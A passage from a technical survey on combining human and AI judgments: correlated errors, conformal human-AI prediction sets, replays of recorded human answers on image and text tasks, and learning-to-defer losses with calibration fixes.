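Both partners are calibrated. For example, the person gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on 30 cases, and 27 of them are "yes". Each partner is right on 59 of the 64 cases, but their joint answer is right on only 58. Averaging their probabilities also gives 58 correct answers.

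A partner's report of 0.9 no longer means a 90% chance once the other partner's report is known. Whenever one reports 0.9 and the other 0.4, the truth is "no". A system with past records of both reports could learn this and get all 64 cases right. According to Peng and colleagues, a combination can succeed if it learns from such joint records or if the partners are independent. Designers cannot guarantee independence between a person and a model, so they favour joint records.

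The theorem applies to yes-or-no questions in which both kinds of error cost the same, to rules without randomness, and to systems with no information about how the partners' reports relate. It concerns the worst case, so it does not show that teams usually fail. Peng and colleagues also point out that when the goal is a good probability estimate, judged by squared error, averaging the reports meets the low bar.

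The exception for certainty resembles the human override, where one partner makes the decisions and the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes. But the theorem's guarantee applies only if the partner who steps in is never wrong when they do. A person who is right on 95% of their overrides does not meet this condition, because their overrides could fall on exactly the cases where the model was right.

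### Errors that coincide

A system that picks one of two answers cannot be right when both are wrong. Let e_H and e_M be the error rates of the person and the model, and ρ the correlation between their errors. Then

P(both wrong) = e_H × e_M + ρ × √(e_H(1 − e_H) × e_M(1 − e_M))

For two partners who are each right 80% of the time, this gives the following ceilings.

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Both wrong | Highest possible joint accuracy |
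|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 88% |
| 0.8 | 16.8% | 83.2% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% |

Reaching the ceiling would take a perfect estimate of who is right whenever the partners disagree.

In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) make the stronger claim that above a critical correlation, no rule that uses the two answers and the partners' confidence can beat the better partner. In their model, which comes from signal detection theory, each partner receives a signal with normally distributed noise that tends to be higher when the truth is "yes". Confidence depends on how far the signal lies from a cut-off. For two equally accurate partners whose accuracy is close to chance, they put the critical correlation at roughly that accuracy.

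The strict version of this claim does not hold if the two partners' noise is jointly normal. Adding two equally good signals is then more accurate than using either one alone whenever their correlation is below 1. For example, if two partners are each right 55% of the time and their signals have a correlation of 0.9, their errors have a correlation of about 0.71, which is above the claimed threshold. The sum of their signals is still right 55.1% of the time. This gain is so small that the claim works as a rule of thumb when the partners' accuracy is near chance.

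The formulas give impossible results for more accurate partners. For two partners who are each 80% accurate, the formula for the threshold correlation gives 3.2, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. The paper's bounds on the gain from a difference in the partners' metacognitive sensitivity can also contradict each other. If the better partner errs 1% of the time and the sensitivities differ by 1, the lower bound is 0.20, which is higher than the upper bound of 0.08.

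The paper's data support the milder conclusion that a person and a model gain little from combining their decisions when they make the same errors. In 4,000 human-model pairs on ImageNet-16H, pairs below the threshold gained an average of 4.2 percentage points over the better partner, while pairs above it gained 0.3 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

### A partner of unknown quality

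The correlation matters even more when the partner's reliability is uncertain. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) analyses a person who consults an AI of unknown quality. The mathematics also works with the roles reversed, so it covers a system that receives answers from a person of unknown reliability.

In the reversed version, each partner reports a noisy measurement of some quantity, such as the effect of a treatment. The system knows how accurate the model is and how the two reports vary together. About the person it knows only that the covariance between their report and the truth is at least δ. Let γ be the largest possible covariance between the two partners' errors. Then a fixed positive weight for the person's report reduces the expected squared error in every possible scenario if and only if

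γ < δ × (the share of the variance in the model's report that is noise)

Suppose δ is 0.5, on a scale where the truth has a variance of 1. If noise makes up half of the variance in the model's report, the system can safely use the person's judgment as long as the shared error stays below 0.25. With a better model, where noise makes up only 20% of the variance, the limit falls to 0.10. A better model therefore requires more certainty about a person before the system can safely use their judgment.

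If the person's exact quality were known, the system could benefit from any report that was not redundant, although it might have to give the report a negative weight. When the quality is uncertain, the best weight may be positive in one scenario and negative in another, and then no fixed weight helps in both. This conflict cannot arise if the person's and the system's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, because some positive weight then always helps.

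The exact condition assumes normally distributed errors. Byun and Wilder also proved that a similar condition, that one partner's errors tend to fall as the other's rise, is enough for a much wider class of signals.

They then measured the correlation between human errors and those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, two models from 2025. It was 0.96 on a benchmark of forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. The forecasting figure may partly reflect a simple bias that humans and models shared, because a correction fitted to the human forecasts cut their squared error from 0.514 to 0.154. Prompts that asked the model to reason differently made the correlation negative only once, when the model took a contrarian view of the survey experiments. In that case, using the model's predictions reduced the squared error by about 6% compared with the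 corrected human predictions alone.

### A guarantee for sets of answers

A system can offer guarantees if it has joint records and a more modest goal than picking the single right answer. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, let the joint decision be a short list of answers that should include the true one. The person first proposes a set H, such as two possible diagnoses. The AI then removes some of these and adds others, which produces the final set C. The method keeps C as small as possible on average, subject to two bounds:

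P(y not in C | y in H) ≤ ε

P(y in C | y not in H) ≥ 1 − δ

The first bound limits the harm from trusting the person too little. When the person's set contains the true answer, the AI may remove that answer in at most a share ε of cases. The second bound guards against trusting the person too much by requiring the AI to recover the true answer in at least a share 1 − δ of the cases where the person missed it. Noorani and colleagues call this second property complementarity, but it differs from complementarity in accuracy, because the final set can contain several answers and someone still has to choose one.

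Two thresholds are enough to define the best set. An answer the person proposed stays in the set if the model gives it a probability of at least 1 − b, and an answer they did not propose is added if its probability is at least 1 − a. Suppose 1 − b is 5% and 1 − a is 40%. A doctor proposes flu and a cold, and the model gives flu 50%, pneumonia 42%, a cold 3% and everything else 5% in total. The final set is flu and pneumonia.

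The proof weighs the one unit of length that each answer adds to the list against the answer's contribution towards one of the two bounds. An answer with probability p contributes λ₁ × p towards the first bound if the person proposed it, or λ₂ × p towards the second if they did not. It is worth including when this contribution is at least 1, so the threshold for p is 1/λ₁ for answers the person proposed and 1/λ₂ for the others.

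The thresholds are the same for every case, so the person's proposal counts for as much on a blurred image as on a sharp one, just as it would under a fixed weight based on the person's overall reliability. The proof that the sets are as small as possible assumes that the person's set depends only on what the system can see. If the person uses information the system can't see, the two bounds can still hold, but a method that accounted for that information could produce smaller sets.

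### Fitting the two thresholds

To fit the thresholds, the system needs past cases with the person's set, the model's probabilities and the true answer. It scores each case as 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true answer. It then uses the scores from cases where the person's set contained the true answer to determine b, and the scores from the other cases to determine a.

For example, suppose the person's set contained the truth in 99 past cases and ε is 5%. The system ranks the 99 scores from lowest to highest and uses the 95th as b. If a new case is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, its score is at or below b with at least 95% probability. This technique, called conformal prediction, also works with a poor model, but the lists get longer.

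The second threshold is hard to set for people who rarely make mistakes, because the system has few misses to learn from. A recovery target of 95% requires at least 19 recorded misses. With fewer, the formula returns an infinite threshold, and the final set contains every possible answer.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the new case could have come anywhere in the sequence of past ones without changing the probabilities. Drift breaks this assumption, and so does a person who learns how the AI treats their proposals and starts proposing longer or shorter sets.

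Noorani and colleagues therefore also give an online version, which adjusts the thresholds after each case. If the person's set contained the truth and the AI removed it, the threshold b rises by η(1 − ε), where η is a chosen step size. If the AI kept it, b falls by ηε. The other threshold changes in the same way after cases in which the person's set missed the truth. The long-run error rates approach their targets no matter how the cases or the person's behaviour change. With ε and η both at 0.05, the observed rate of harm is within about 2 percentage points of the target after 1,000 cases in which the person's set contained the truth. But the method needs the true answer after every case, which is often unavailable in a clinic.

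### How the sets performed

The table shows how often each set contained the true answer and, after the comma, how many answers it held on average. The researchers tuned the model-only sets to contain the true answer about as often as the joint sets, so those two differ mainly in how many answers they hold.

| Task | Human set | Joint set | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with the most noise, two labels proposed | 80.1%, 2.00 | 90.2%, 1.49 | 90.7%, 1.65 |
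| Photographs with less noise, one label proposed | 92.6%, 1.00 | 97.6%, 1.43 | 97.6%, 2.27 |
| Synthetic patients, two diagnoses proposed, GPT-5 | 87%, 1.95 | 93%, 1.65 | 93%, 1.95 |
| Synthetic patients, one diagnosis proposed, GPT-4o | 71%, 1.00 | 90%, 2.84 | 88%, 4.64 |

In the first row, the limit on harm was 5% and the recovery target was 70%. In 1,000 such cases, about 800 of the sets chosen by the person contain the correct answer, and the AI may remove it from 40 of them. The AI adds the correct answer to about 140 of the 200 sets that lacked it, so around 900 sets contain it in the end.

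The joint sets were smaller than the model's own in all four rows, so the human proposals added information. With the weaker GPT-4o, the joint sets were much larger than the human ones, because the model was poor at telling which answers to add. In a fifth task, predicting crime rates, the sets were intervals, and the joint intervals were a little narrower than the model's.

However, no individual person proposed any of these sets. The sets for the photographs contained the labels that several people had chosen most often, which are likely to be better than one person's answer. The diagnoses came from a rule-based medical system, and the crime-rate intervals were the true values with random noise added. These experiments test the method's mathematics and efficiency but do not show how it would work with a single doctor.

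### Several rounds of conversation

In a conversation, the AI's first list can change the person's next proposal, so past cases no longer show how the person will behave. *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) extends the online method to this setting. In each round, the person proposes a list and writes a message, and the AI replies with its own list and message. The person decides when to stop, and the system then receives the true answer and adjusts its thresholds.

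Users have to define what counts as harm. The AI might have to keep a true answer that is in the person's latest set, one that the person has proposed twice in a row, or one that they have proposed at any point. A case counts as one violation if the AI breaks the rule in any round. After T cases, the share of violations is at most

ε + (1 + η) / (ηT)

With a step size of 0.1, the extra term shrinks to one percentage point after 1,100 cases. The same bound holds for failures to recover an answer, with δ in place of ε. Neither bound requires any assumption about how the person behaves.

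This version measures harm as a share of all cases, whereas the single-round version measures it as a share of the cases in which the person's set contained the true answer. The difference matters when people are often wrong. If their sets contain the true answer in only half of all cases, a 5% limit in this version lets the AI drop the true answer in 10% of the cases where they had it.

Noorani and colleagues tested the method with 50 people who each counted shapes in 20 cluttered images. Participants saw each image for one second and proposed a range of three numbers. An AI assistant that saw a noisier copy of the image then showed its own set, and participants could revise their range after another half-second look. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions with different limits, and the observed error rates settled near their targets even though the people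 varied.

The AI's sets also changed what people believed. In the version with a 5% limit on harm, participants who began with the true number in their range abandoned it 35.3% of the time when the AI's set left it out, compared with 5.1% otherwise. In a version with a 30% limit, participants who began without the true number added it 35.8% of the time when the AI's set included it, compared with 6.4% otherwise. Harder images may explain part of these gaps, because both the person and the AI are more likely to err on them. Random assignment to the two limits provides better evidence, since people abandoned true answers more often under the 30% limit than under the 5% limit. So when a system wrongly discards a person's answer, it can also lead that person to abandon it.

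### An average guarantee and a single case

A 5% limit on harm applies to the average risk across patients, so some patients can face a much higher risk. Suppose that 90% of the cases in which the doctor's set contains the true diagnosis are easy, and the AI never removes the true diagnosis in those cases. It can then remove the true diagnosis in half of the remaining, hard cases and still meet the limit, which leaves patients with hard cases facing a 50% risk.

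No method can extend the exact guarantee to every individual without assumptions about how the data arise, as Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. According to *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025), when the features of a case are continuous, like blood pressure or age, a method designed to give such a guarantee anyway has to return a trivial set, one too broad to be useful. We cannot determine from past cases alone the error rate for a patient whose exact combination of features has never occurred before.

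The guarantee is also an average over the different sets of past cases that a system might learn from. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) warns that, for some methods, this average can be acceptable even when there is a substantial chance of getting a completely unreliable system. The risk is smaller for the single-round method, because the system fits its thresholds on cases that it did not use to train the model. With 99 past cases and a 5% limit, the true rate of harm typically varies by about 2 percentage points across fitted systems, so one hospital's system might remove 3% of correct answers and another's 7%.

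A hospital can get closer to individual guarantees by fitting separate thresholds for groups defined in advance, such as emergency and routine patients. Each group then needs enough records of its own, including at least 19 misses if the recovery target is 95%.

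## Experiments that combine recorded human answers with model outputs

Proofs can show what a system could gain from knowing how reliable a human answer is, but measuring that gain requires data from real people. Researchers usually record people's answers to a set of questions, which they answer alone, often with confidence ratings. One or more models answer the same questions. The researchers then combine the human and model answers under different rules and check each joint answer against a reference answer, usually on questions not used to fit the rule.

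Every rule receives the same human answers, so any difference in accuracy between two rules comes from the rules themselves. People answer without seeing the model's output, so they can't copy its mistakes. Researchers can also reuse the answers to test new models or rules.

A replay of recorded answers leaves out how people react to working with a model. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected human judgments on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans and deceptive answers by AI systems. Some people worked alone, while others first saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model. On questions that Sonnet got wrong on its own, the most common answer among three people was right 36.7% of the time when they worked alone and 20.6% when they saw the candidates. This suggests that a replay can overstate how often people would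 correct a model whose output they can see, although the comparison does not establish that seeing the candidates caused the difference.

Replays can also err in the other direction, because the person and the model usually get the same image or text, so the person rarely has information the model lacks.

### Adding one human label to a model's probabilities

Many replays use ImageNet-16H, a set of noisy photographs that Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues introduced in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022). They distorted each of 1,200 photographs from 16 classes, such as bear, oven and bicycle, at four levels of noise, which gave 4,800 images. Each of 145 people labelled 200 images and rated their confidence in every label as low, medium or high. At least six people labelled each image. The models were five image classifiers from the 2010s, so their accuracies are outdated,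 but researchers still use the human answers.

Kerrigan and colleagues tested their combination rule without using the confidence ratings. The rule multiplies a model's calibrated probabilities by entries from a human confusion matrix. They also used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, with about 50 human labels per photograph. They drew one human label at random for every image. The table shows some of the error rates.

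| Images and model | Person | Model | Joint answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-110 | 4.6% | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-10H, DenseNet | 4.6% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| ImageNet-16H with the least noise, VGG-19 | 10.0% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet-16H with the most noise, VGG-19 | 39.8% | 22.1% | 19.6% |

In all 12 comparisons by Kerrigan and colleagues, the joint answer had the lowest error rate. Adding ResNet-110's output improved on the person's answers even though the model alone made more than twice as many errors as the person. Most of the benefit on CIFAR-10H came from the model's probabilities for each image. When Kerrigan and colleagues reduced the model's output to a single label and gave the model its own confusion matrix, the joint answer was no better than the better of the person or the model alone for three of the four models.

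The rule works with only ten labelled examples because it starts from the guess that the person is about as accurate as the classifier. Ten examples were also enough to calibrate the models. For ResNet-110, they reduced the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency from 5.2 to 3.0 percentage points, and using 5,000 examples did not reduce it further.

Kerrigan and colleagues also fitted the rule without reference answers. Their algorithm estimates the true labels from the person's current estimated error rates and the model's current estimated calibration, uses those labels to update both estimates, and repeats. This took more human labels, but the joint answer still outperformed both the person and the model. The method would help where reference answers are scarce, but it relies on conditional independence. If the person and the model make the same mistake, the algorithm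 will tend to treat their shared answer as correct.

That assumption nearly held on CIFAR-10H, where the person's label and the model's were almost independent once the true class was fixed. On ImageNet-16H the labels were somewhat dependent, and more so at higher noise. At the lowest noise level there, the joint probabilities were better calibrated than VGG-19's own, with an average gap of 4.0 points against 7.2. At the highest they were worse, at 8.5 against 7.3, which is what double counting would produce. A logistic regression fitted to both answers made fewer errors than the rule on ImageNet-16H, but only after several hundred labelled examples.

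Each human label in these experiments came from a randomly chosen annotator, so the confusion matrix describes how the group tends to err as a whole, not any one annotator. Replacing the matrix with the group's average accuracy gave a higher error rate in many cases once there was enough data to fit the matrix. Neither the matrix nor the average includes information about a particular person's record or the reliability of a particular answer.

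### What a confidence rating adds

Steyvers and colleagues kept the confidence ratings and measured how much information they added. Their Bayesian model assumes that the person and the classifier each receive a noisy score for each of the 16 classes, and that the true class gets a higher score on average. The classifier's scores determine the probabilities it reports. The person's scores are not observed, but the person usually names the class with the highest score and tends to report more confidence when that score is higher. The model allows the person's and classifier's scores to be correlated, so it does not need to assume conditional independence. An algorithm then estimates the unknown quantities, including the correct labels of the test images.

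They ran the combination with and without each of three components: the human confidence ratings, the machine's probabilities, and an error model that corrects for each partner's typical mistakes in each class. The results show what the human ratings add in different circumstances. Each cell shows joint accuracy without the ratings and then with them.

| What else the system uses | Least noise | Most noise |
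|---|---|---|
| Machine probabilities and error model | 92.8% → 93.3% | 73.8% → 74.8% |
| Machine probabilities only | 92.5% → 92.7% | 70.7% → 72.2% |
| Error model only | 90.1% → 91.1% | 67.4% → 70.1% |
| Neither | 89.5% → 90.3% | 63.6% → 68.6% |

Adding human confidence ratings raises accuracy by 0.2 to 5 percentage points. The gain is largest when the system has little other information, because the rating is then the only clue to which partner to follow. A well-designed system would also use the machine's probabilities and an error model. With both included, the ratings added between 0.4 and 1.0 points across the four noise levels, reaching 1.0 on the noisiest images. Asking for a rating takes little effort, so the gain may still be worth having, but it is far below what a perfect estimate of reliability could deliver.

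Even this small gain can't be attributed entirely to information about individual decisions. Steyvers and colleagues had few answers from each of the 145 participants, so they used one set of parameters for everyone. The baseline therefore reflects people's average reliability in each class, not differences between participants. If careful participants also gave more "high" ratings, the ratings partly indicated who had answered. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to give the system each person's own record first and then add the ratings. None of the replays described here did this.

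Confidence made more difference in a task for experts reported in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2025). The task used 100 pairs of abstracts from neuroscience papers. One abstract in each pair gave the real findings, and GPT-4 had altered the findings in the other. Each of 171 neuroscientists judged three pairs, choosing the abstract they thought was real and marking their confidence on a slider. After exclusions, 503 answers remained. The study combined these with the answers of three Llama 2 language models, released in 2023. Each model chose the abstract whose wording it could predict better, and the size of the difference served as its confidence.

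The researchers used the logistic regression described earlier to combine the answers, fitting it on 99 pairs at a time and testing it on the remaining one. The models were more accurate than the experts, but adding an expert improved every team of one, two or three models.

The experts were right more often when they were more confident. They were right on 63.2% of answers with low confidence, 66.5% with moderate confidence and 81.9% with high confidence, or about 70% overall. In log-odds, this gives a low-confidence answer a weight of 0.54 and a high-confidence answer a weight of 1.51, nearly three times as much. Suppose a model gives one abstract a probability of 75%, a weight of 1.10, and the expert chooses the other. A system that used the experts' 70% average would give every expert answer a weight of 0.84 and always follow the model in this case. If the system used the confidence ratings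 instead, it would follow a highly confident expert and estimate a 60% chance that the expert was right.

When the researchers set every confidence score to 1, joint accuracy fell, and adding an expert no longer reliably improved it. But this change removed both the models' and the experts' confidence, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from each. The system also couldn't have used each expert's past record, because three answers are too few to estimate anyone's accuracy.

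The researchers also tried the logistic regression on ImageNet-16H, where removing all confidence made no detectable difference to the accuracy of human-machine teams at the highest noise level. This is hard to reconcile with Steyvers and colleagues' finding that removing both partners' confidence reduced joint accuracy from 74.8% to 67.4% at that level. The two studies used different rules for combining answers, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The statistical test also compared average accuracies across teams that varied a good deal, so it could easily have missed a one-point effect, though it would probably have detected a seven-point effect.

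### People who know when they are right

Average accuracy and discrimination can vary separately from person to person. Li and Steyvers used this in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making* to estimate the benefit of discrimination at a fixed level of accuracy. This estimate comes closest to isolating decision-level information.

This experiment again used ImageNet-16H, pairing individual participants with each of 20 versions of the image classifiers. Each participant's accuracy was estimated separately at low, medium and high confidence, and each classifier's accuracy in ten bands of confidence. On each image, the joint answer came from whichever partner had the higher estimated accuracy. For example, if a participant was right on 90% of their high-confidence answers, the system followed those answers unless the classifier's confidence fell in a band with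 accuracy above 90%.

Li and Steyvers then fitted a regression that predicted joint accuracy from the person's accuracy, the model's accuracy and the person's discrimination, on the same 0-to-1 scale as before. The coefficient for discrimination was 0.06 (standard error 0.006). If the coefficient is in raw units, raising someone's discrimination from 0.70 to 0.80 at the same accuracy would add about 0.6 percentage points to joint accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues found a gain of similar size from adding confidence ratings.

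This figure is uncertain for several reasons. Li and Steyvers calculated each participant's accuracy at each confidence level from the same 200 images on which they scored the joint answers, which inflates the combination's measured accuracy. The images also varied in noise, so a participant could show good discrimination just by being confident on clear images and unsure on noisy ones. A system could measure the noise directly, without a person. The gains in the table above don't have this problem, because Steyvers and colleagues calculated them separately for each noise level. Li and Steyvers also report 200 participants and 4,000 pairs, although the dataset has 145 participants.

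With one version of VGG-19, some participants were less accurate than others but had better discrimination and produced a more accurate joint answer. Each example rests on 200 images and could be due to chance, so the regression is better evidence. The theory also implies that such reversals depend on a competent model. In the earlier example, where the model was right 70% of the time, the less accurate person was the better partner by about four points. If the model only guesses between two classes, the formula gives an advantage of about 0.4 points, because replacing a doubtful human answer with a guess helps little.

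The formula predicted joint accuracy well overall, with a correlation of 0.92 between predicted and replayed results. However, it overestimated how much discrimination raises joint accuracy, at least for the classifiers, whose discrimination had a coefficient of 0.15 in the predicted accuracies and 0.07 in the replayed ones.

### Corrections that replace the model's estimate

Collins and colleagues studied feature-based models in which a person's correction of a feature overwrites the model's own estimate, without weighing the two. They let people enter a probability instead of a yes or no, to see how the models perform when the person is unsure.

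Their first dataset, UMNIST, simulates the person. Each example contains ten handwritten digits, each a zero or a one, and the model has to give their sum. The features are the individual digits. The researchers created uncertainty by blending a digit with an image of the opposite one and setting the correction to match, so a slightly blurred "1" might come with a probability of 0.8. Part of the lost benefit was unavoidable because a blended digit contains less information. Training on uncertain labels recovered another part, which had been lost because the models weren't used to such input. Training on very uncertain labels made the models worse again.

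The second dataset, CUB-S, contains real human uncertainty. Collins and colleagues asked each of 89 people to describe two bird photographs by 28 features, such as wing colour and beak shape, and to spread probabilities over the possible values, which gave 4,984 annotations. The set is harder than usual because the models had misclassified about half of the photographs. The models did not handle these answers well. Some corrections changed a wrong species to the right one, but others did the reverse. Models trained on uncertain labels again did somewhat better.

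Most of the 89 people were reasonably well calibrated, although the many easy zeros they gave to rare colours improved their scores. A few were very poorly calibrated. On average, people underestimated the probability of unlikely values and overestimated that of likely ones, and they often rounded to 0 or 100. The reference answers were averages over all the photographs of a species, so someone who accurately described an unusual bird could be marked wrong.

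Such a system over-trusts people even when they can express doubt, because their correction still replaces the model's estimate. Suppose the model is 95% sure that a wing is blue, and a person who can barely see the wing puts the probability at 60%. The system then lowers its estimate to 60%, even though the person also thought blue was more likely. If the two estimates rested on independent evidence and the prior probability of blue was 50%, combining them would raise the probability to about 97%.

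Collins and colleagues did not test a rule for weighing corrections or adjust for each person's accuracy. Their experiments therefore show that uncertain corrections can do damage, but not how much of it an estimate of reliability would prevent. On the older bird annotations from which they built CUB-S, accuracy was markedly higher when corrections were averaged over many annotators than when they came from one person, which suggests that pooling can help.

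### How large a gap in accuracy a team can tolerate

A person can be less accurate than a machine and still be worth consulting. Steyvers and colleagues derived how much less accurate the person can be. Their test is stricter than complementarity usually implies, because a person and a machine together must be more accurate than either two people or two machines. This test suits a designer who already has one classifier and could add either a person or a second classifier.

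Let s(M) and s(H) be the strength of the machine's and the person's signals, meaning how far the score of the true class stands above the others on average, in units of the noise. Let ρ be the correlation between their scores. If both partners have the same amount of noise, the best combination is as accurate as a single classifier of strength S, where

S² = s(M)² + (s(H) − ρ × s(M))² / (1 − ρ²)

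In this rearranged version of their formula, the last term is the person's contribution. It is zero when s(H) equals ρ × s(M), because the person's score is then a noisier copy of the machine's. The lower the correlation, the weaker the person's signal can be before their contribution falls to zero. Replacing the person with a second machine of the same strength as the first would give S² = 2 × s(M)² / (1 + ρ'), where ρ' is the correlation between the two machines.

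For the photographs, the correlation was about 0.33 between people and machines, 0.62 between two people and 0.71 between two machines. With these values, adding a person to a machine is better than adding a second machine if the person's signal is at least 72% as strong as the machine's. With 16 classes and a machine that is right 80% of the time, the person must be right about 57% of the time. If the person's scores were uncorrelated with the machine's, being right 29% of the time would be enough. If a person is right 80% of the time, a machine must be right about 63% of the time to be a more useful addition than a second person.

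Steyvers and colleagues checked the prediction against 320 replayed combinations of classifiers, training levels and noise levels, and described the range of tolerable gaps as relatively narrow. The result also assumes that the strengths and the correlation are known. It is an upper limit on what a combination could achieve, and a rule fitted to limited data may fall short of it.

### Replays with models from 2025 and 2026

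More recent replays use language models and harder questions, and their gains are smaller. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports the most favourable result, from a fact-checking task. The system used the AI's rating when the AI's confidence was above 0.62 and the majority vote of several people otherwise. This raised accuracy from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%. People were less accurate than the AI overall, but more accurate on the 280 examples where the AI was unsure. The rule depends only on the AI's confidence, so it treats the human vote as equally reliable on all of those examples.

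In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) recorded people's confidence in their answers. More than 420 people answered questions on general knowledge, factual claims, long texts and deception, with three to five human answers per question. The researchers paired these answers with those of GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. They converted the stated confidence of both the people and the model into estimated accuracy, then tested several rules for choosing between their answers. One rule chose the answer with the higher estimated accuracy, and another used the human answer only when human confidence was high and the model's was low.

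Shi and colleagues extended this work to 3,957 questions on AI safety tasks, with 416 human raters and models from the Sonnet and Gemini families. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method and human-model pairing. The table gives their results for Sonnet and for people working without AI help, but the joint figure is an average over all 260 combinations. The last column gives the accuracy of a perfect chooser, which picks the right answer whenever either the person or the model has it.

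| Replay | People (vote) | AI | Joint answer | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% | about 78% |
| Shi and colleagues | 62.5% | 65.3% | 0.3 points below the better side | 78.0% |

The 0.4-point gain in the study by Xu and colleagues amounts to about four of the 952 test questions. The result of Shi and colleagues is more discouraging than it looks, because for each of the 260 combinations they counted only the rule that scored best on the test questions, which favours the rules.

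These failures occurred despite useful human answers. In Shi and colleagues' data, the correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors, so people complemented either model better than the other model did. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, while the reverse was true on 15.5%. When exactly one side was right, it was the people 45% of the time. To improve on Sonnet alone, a rule that switches to the human answer has to find questions where that share is above 50%, because each wrong switch cancels out a right one.

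The confidence scores were too weak a guide to correctness for this. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence had similar distributions for its right and wrong answers. Shi and colleagues found that better calibration did not necessarily help to identify errors, as one would expect if the scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The choice of questions and people limits how far these results apply. Shi and colleagues selected tasks on which their screening models scored below 70%, and Xu and colleagues left out a set of factual questions on which GPT-5-mini scored 98.3%. On the many tasks where models rarely err, people would have less to correct. But the participants were online workers, not specialists. Even when several of them voted, they were right on only 12.5% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts. Specialists might have given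 the system more correct answers and been better at judging when they were right.

Both studies also treated people as interchangeable. Xu and colleagues fitted one curve from confidence to accuracy for all participants, and Shi and colleagues merged three raters' answers into one before choosing between it and the model's answer. Neither design can show how much a rater's track record would have helped, or how much the rater's confidence would have added to that record.

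## Tests of deferral systems with simulated experts

A deferral system can learn one person's strengths and weaknesses from examples that each contain a case, its true label and that person's answer. Training a neural network can take 50,000 such examples, and hardly anyone has labelled that many cases. Researchers therefore usually use a short program, called a simulated or synthetic expert, to supply the answers. For example, Mozannar and Sontag used CIFAR-10, the set of 60,000 small photographs from which CIFAR-10H takes its images. Their simulated expert recognised some of the ten classes perfectly and guessed on the others.

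### How a system learns when to defer

Mozannar and Sontag gave a classifier one more output than there are classes, and the extra output stands for "defer". A softmax function turns the raw scores of all the outputs into positive shares that add up to 1. Let s(k) be the share of class k and s(defer) the share of the extra output. For each training triple, the loss is

loss = −log s(y) − [h = y] × log s(defer)

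The bracket [h = y] equals 1 if the person's answer was right and 0 if wrong. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average loss. Researchers call this a surrogate loss because it stands in for the number of wrong decisions, which is very hard to minimise directly.

The first term rewards a large share for the true class. The second rewards a large share for deferral, but only on cases that the person got right. Any share that goes to deferral leaves less for the true class, which raises the loss when the person was wrong and creates a trade-off between the two terms when the person was right.

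Suppose many cases look the same to the system. Class k is the true one in a proportion P(k) of them, and the person is right in a proportion r. The average loss is then a weighted sum of logarithms, and the weights P(k) and r add up to 1 + r. The sum is smallest when each output's share is proportional to its weight:

s(k) = P(k) / (1 + r)

s(defer) = r / (1 + r)

All the shares have the same denominator, so deferral gets the largest share exactly when r, the probability that the person is right, exceeds the probability of the most likely class. This matches the optimal deferral rule. If the two classes have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 and the person is right 90% of the time, the shares are 0.37 and 0.16 for the classes and 0.47 for deferral, so the system defers.

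An older approach trains one network to classify and another to predict whether the person will be right, then compares their confidence. With unlimited data, it leads to the same decisions as Mozannar and Sontag's single network. With 2,000 training photographs and a simulated expert that knew five classes, it reached 62.3% accuracy, while the single network reached 70.1%. A single network can also use its capacity on the cases that the person does not handle well, at the expense of the others.

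Deferral can make a system less fair even when the person is fair. In a test on detecting abusive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert that was 90% accurate both on tweets in African-American English and on all others. The classifier alone wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English at a rate 23 percentage points higher than other harmless tweets. For the expert, the gap was 3 points. When the older two-network approach combined the classifier with the expert, the gap grew to 45 points, and the single network did not reduce it significantly.

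### Estimates above 100%

The decision to defer depends only on which share is largest. To learn how reliable the person is, the system has to work backwards from the deferral share:

r = s(defer) / (1 − s(defer))

A share of 0.474 gives an estimated 90% chance that the person is right, and a share of 0.5 gives 100%. The softmax doesn't keep the share below 0.5, so an overconfident network can produce a share of 0.55, which would give an estimate of 122%.

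In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) simulated an expert that was right on 75% of the photographs from five CIFAR-10 classes and 20% of those from the other five. The estimate of the expert's reliability exceeded 100% on 39.4% of the test photographs. Capping these estimates at 100% still implied that the expert was always right on those photographs, although its accuracy was at most 75% on any class. With the cap, the average gap between estimated and observed reliability was 7.6 percentage points.

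Verma and Nalisnick replaced the softmax with separate yes-or-no questions, one for each class and one for whether the person is right. Each question has its own probability between 0 and 1, so the one for the person directly estimates their reliability. This reduced the gap to 3.0 points without reducing accuracy. The drawback is that the class probabilities no longer have to add up to 1.

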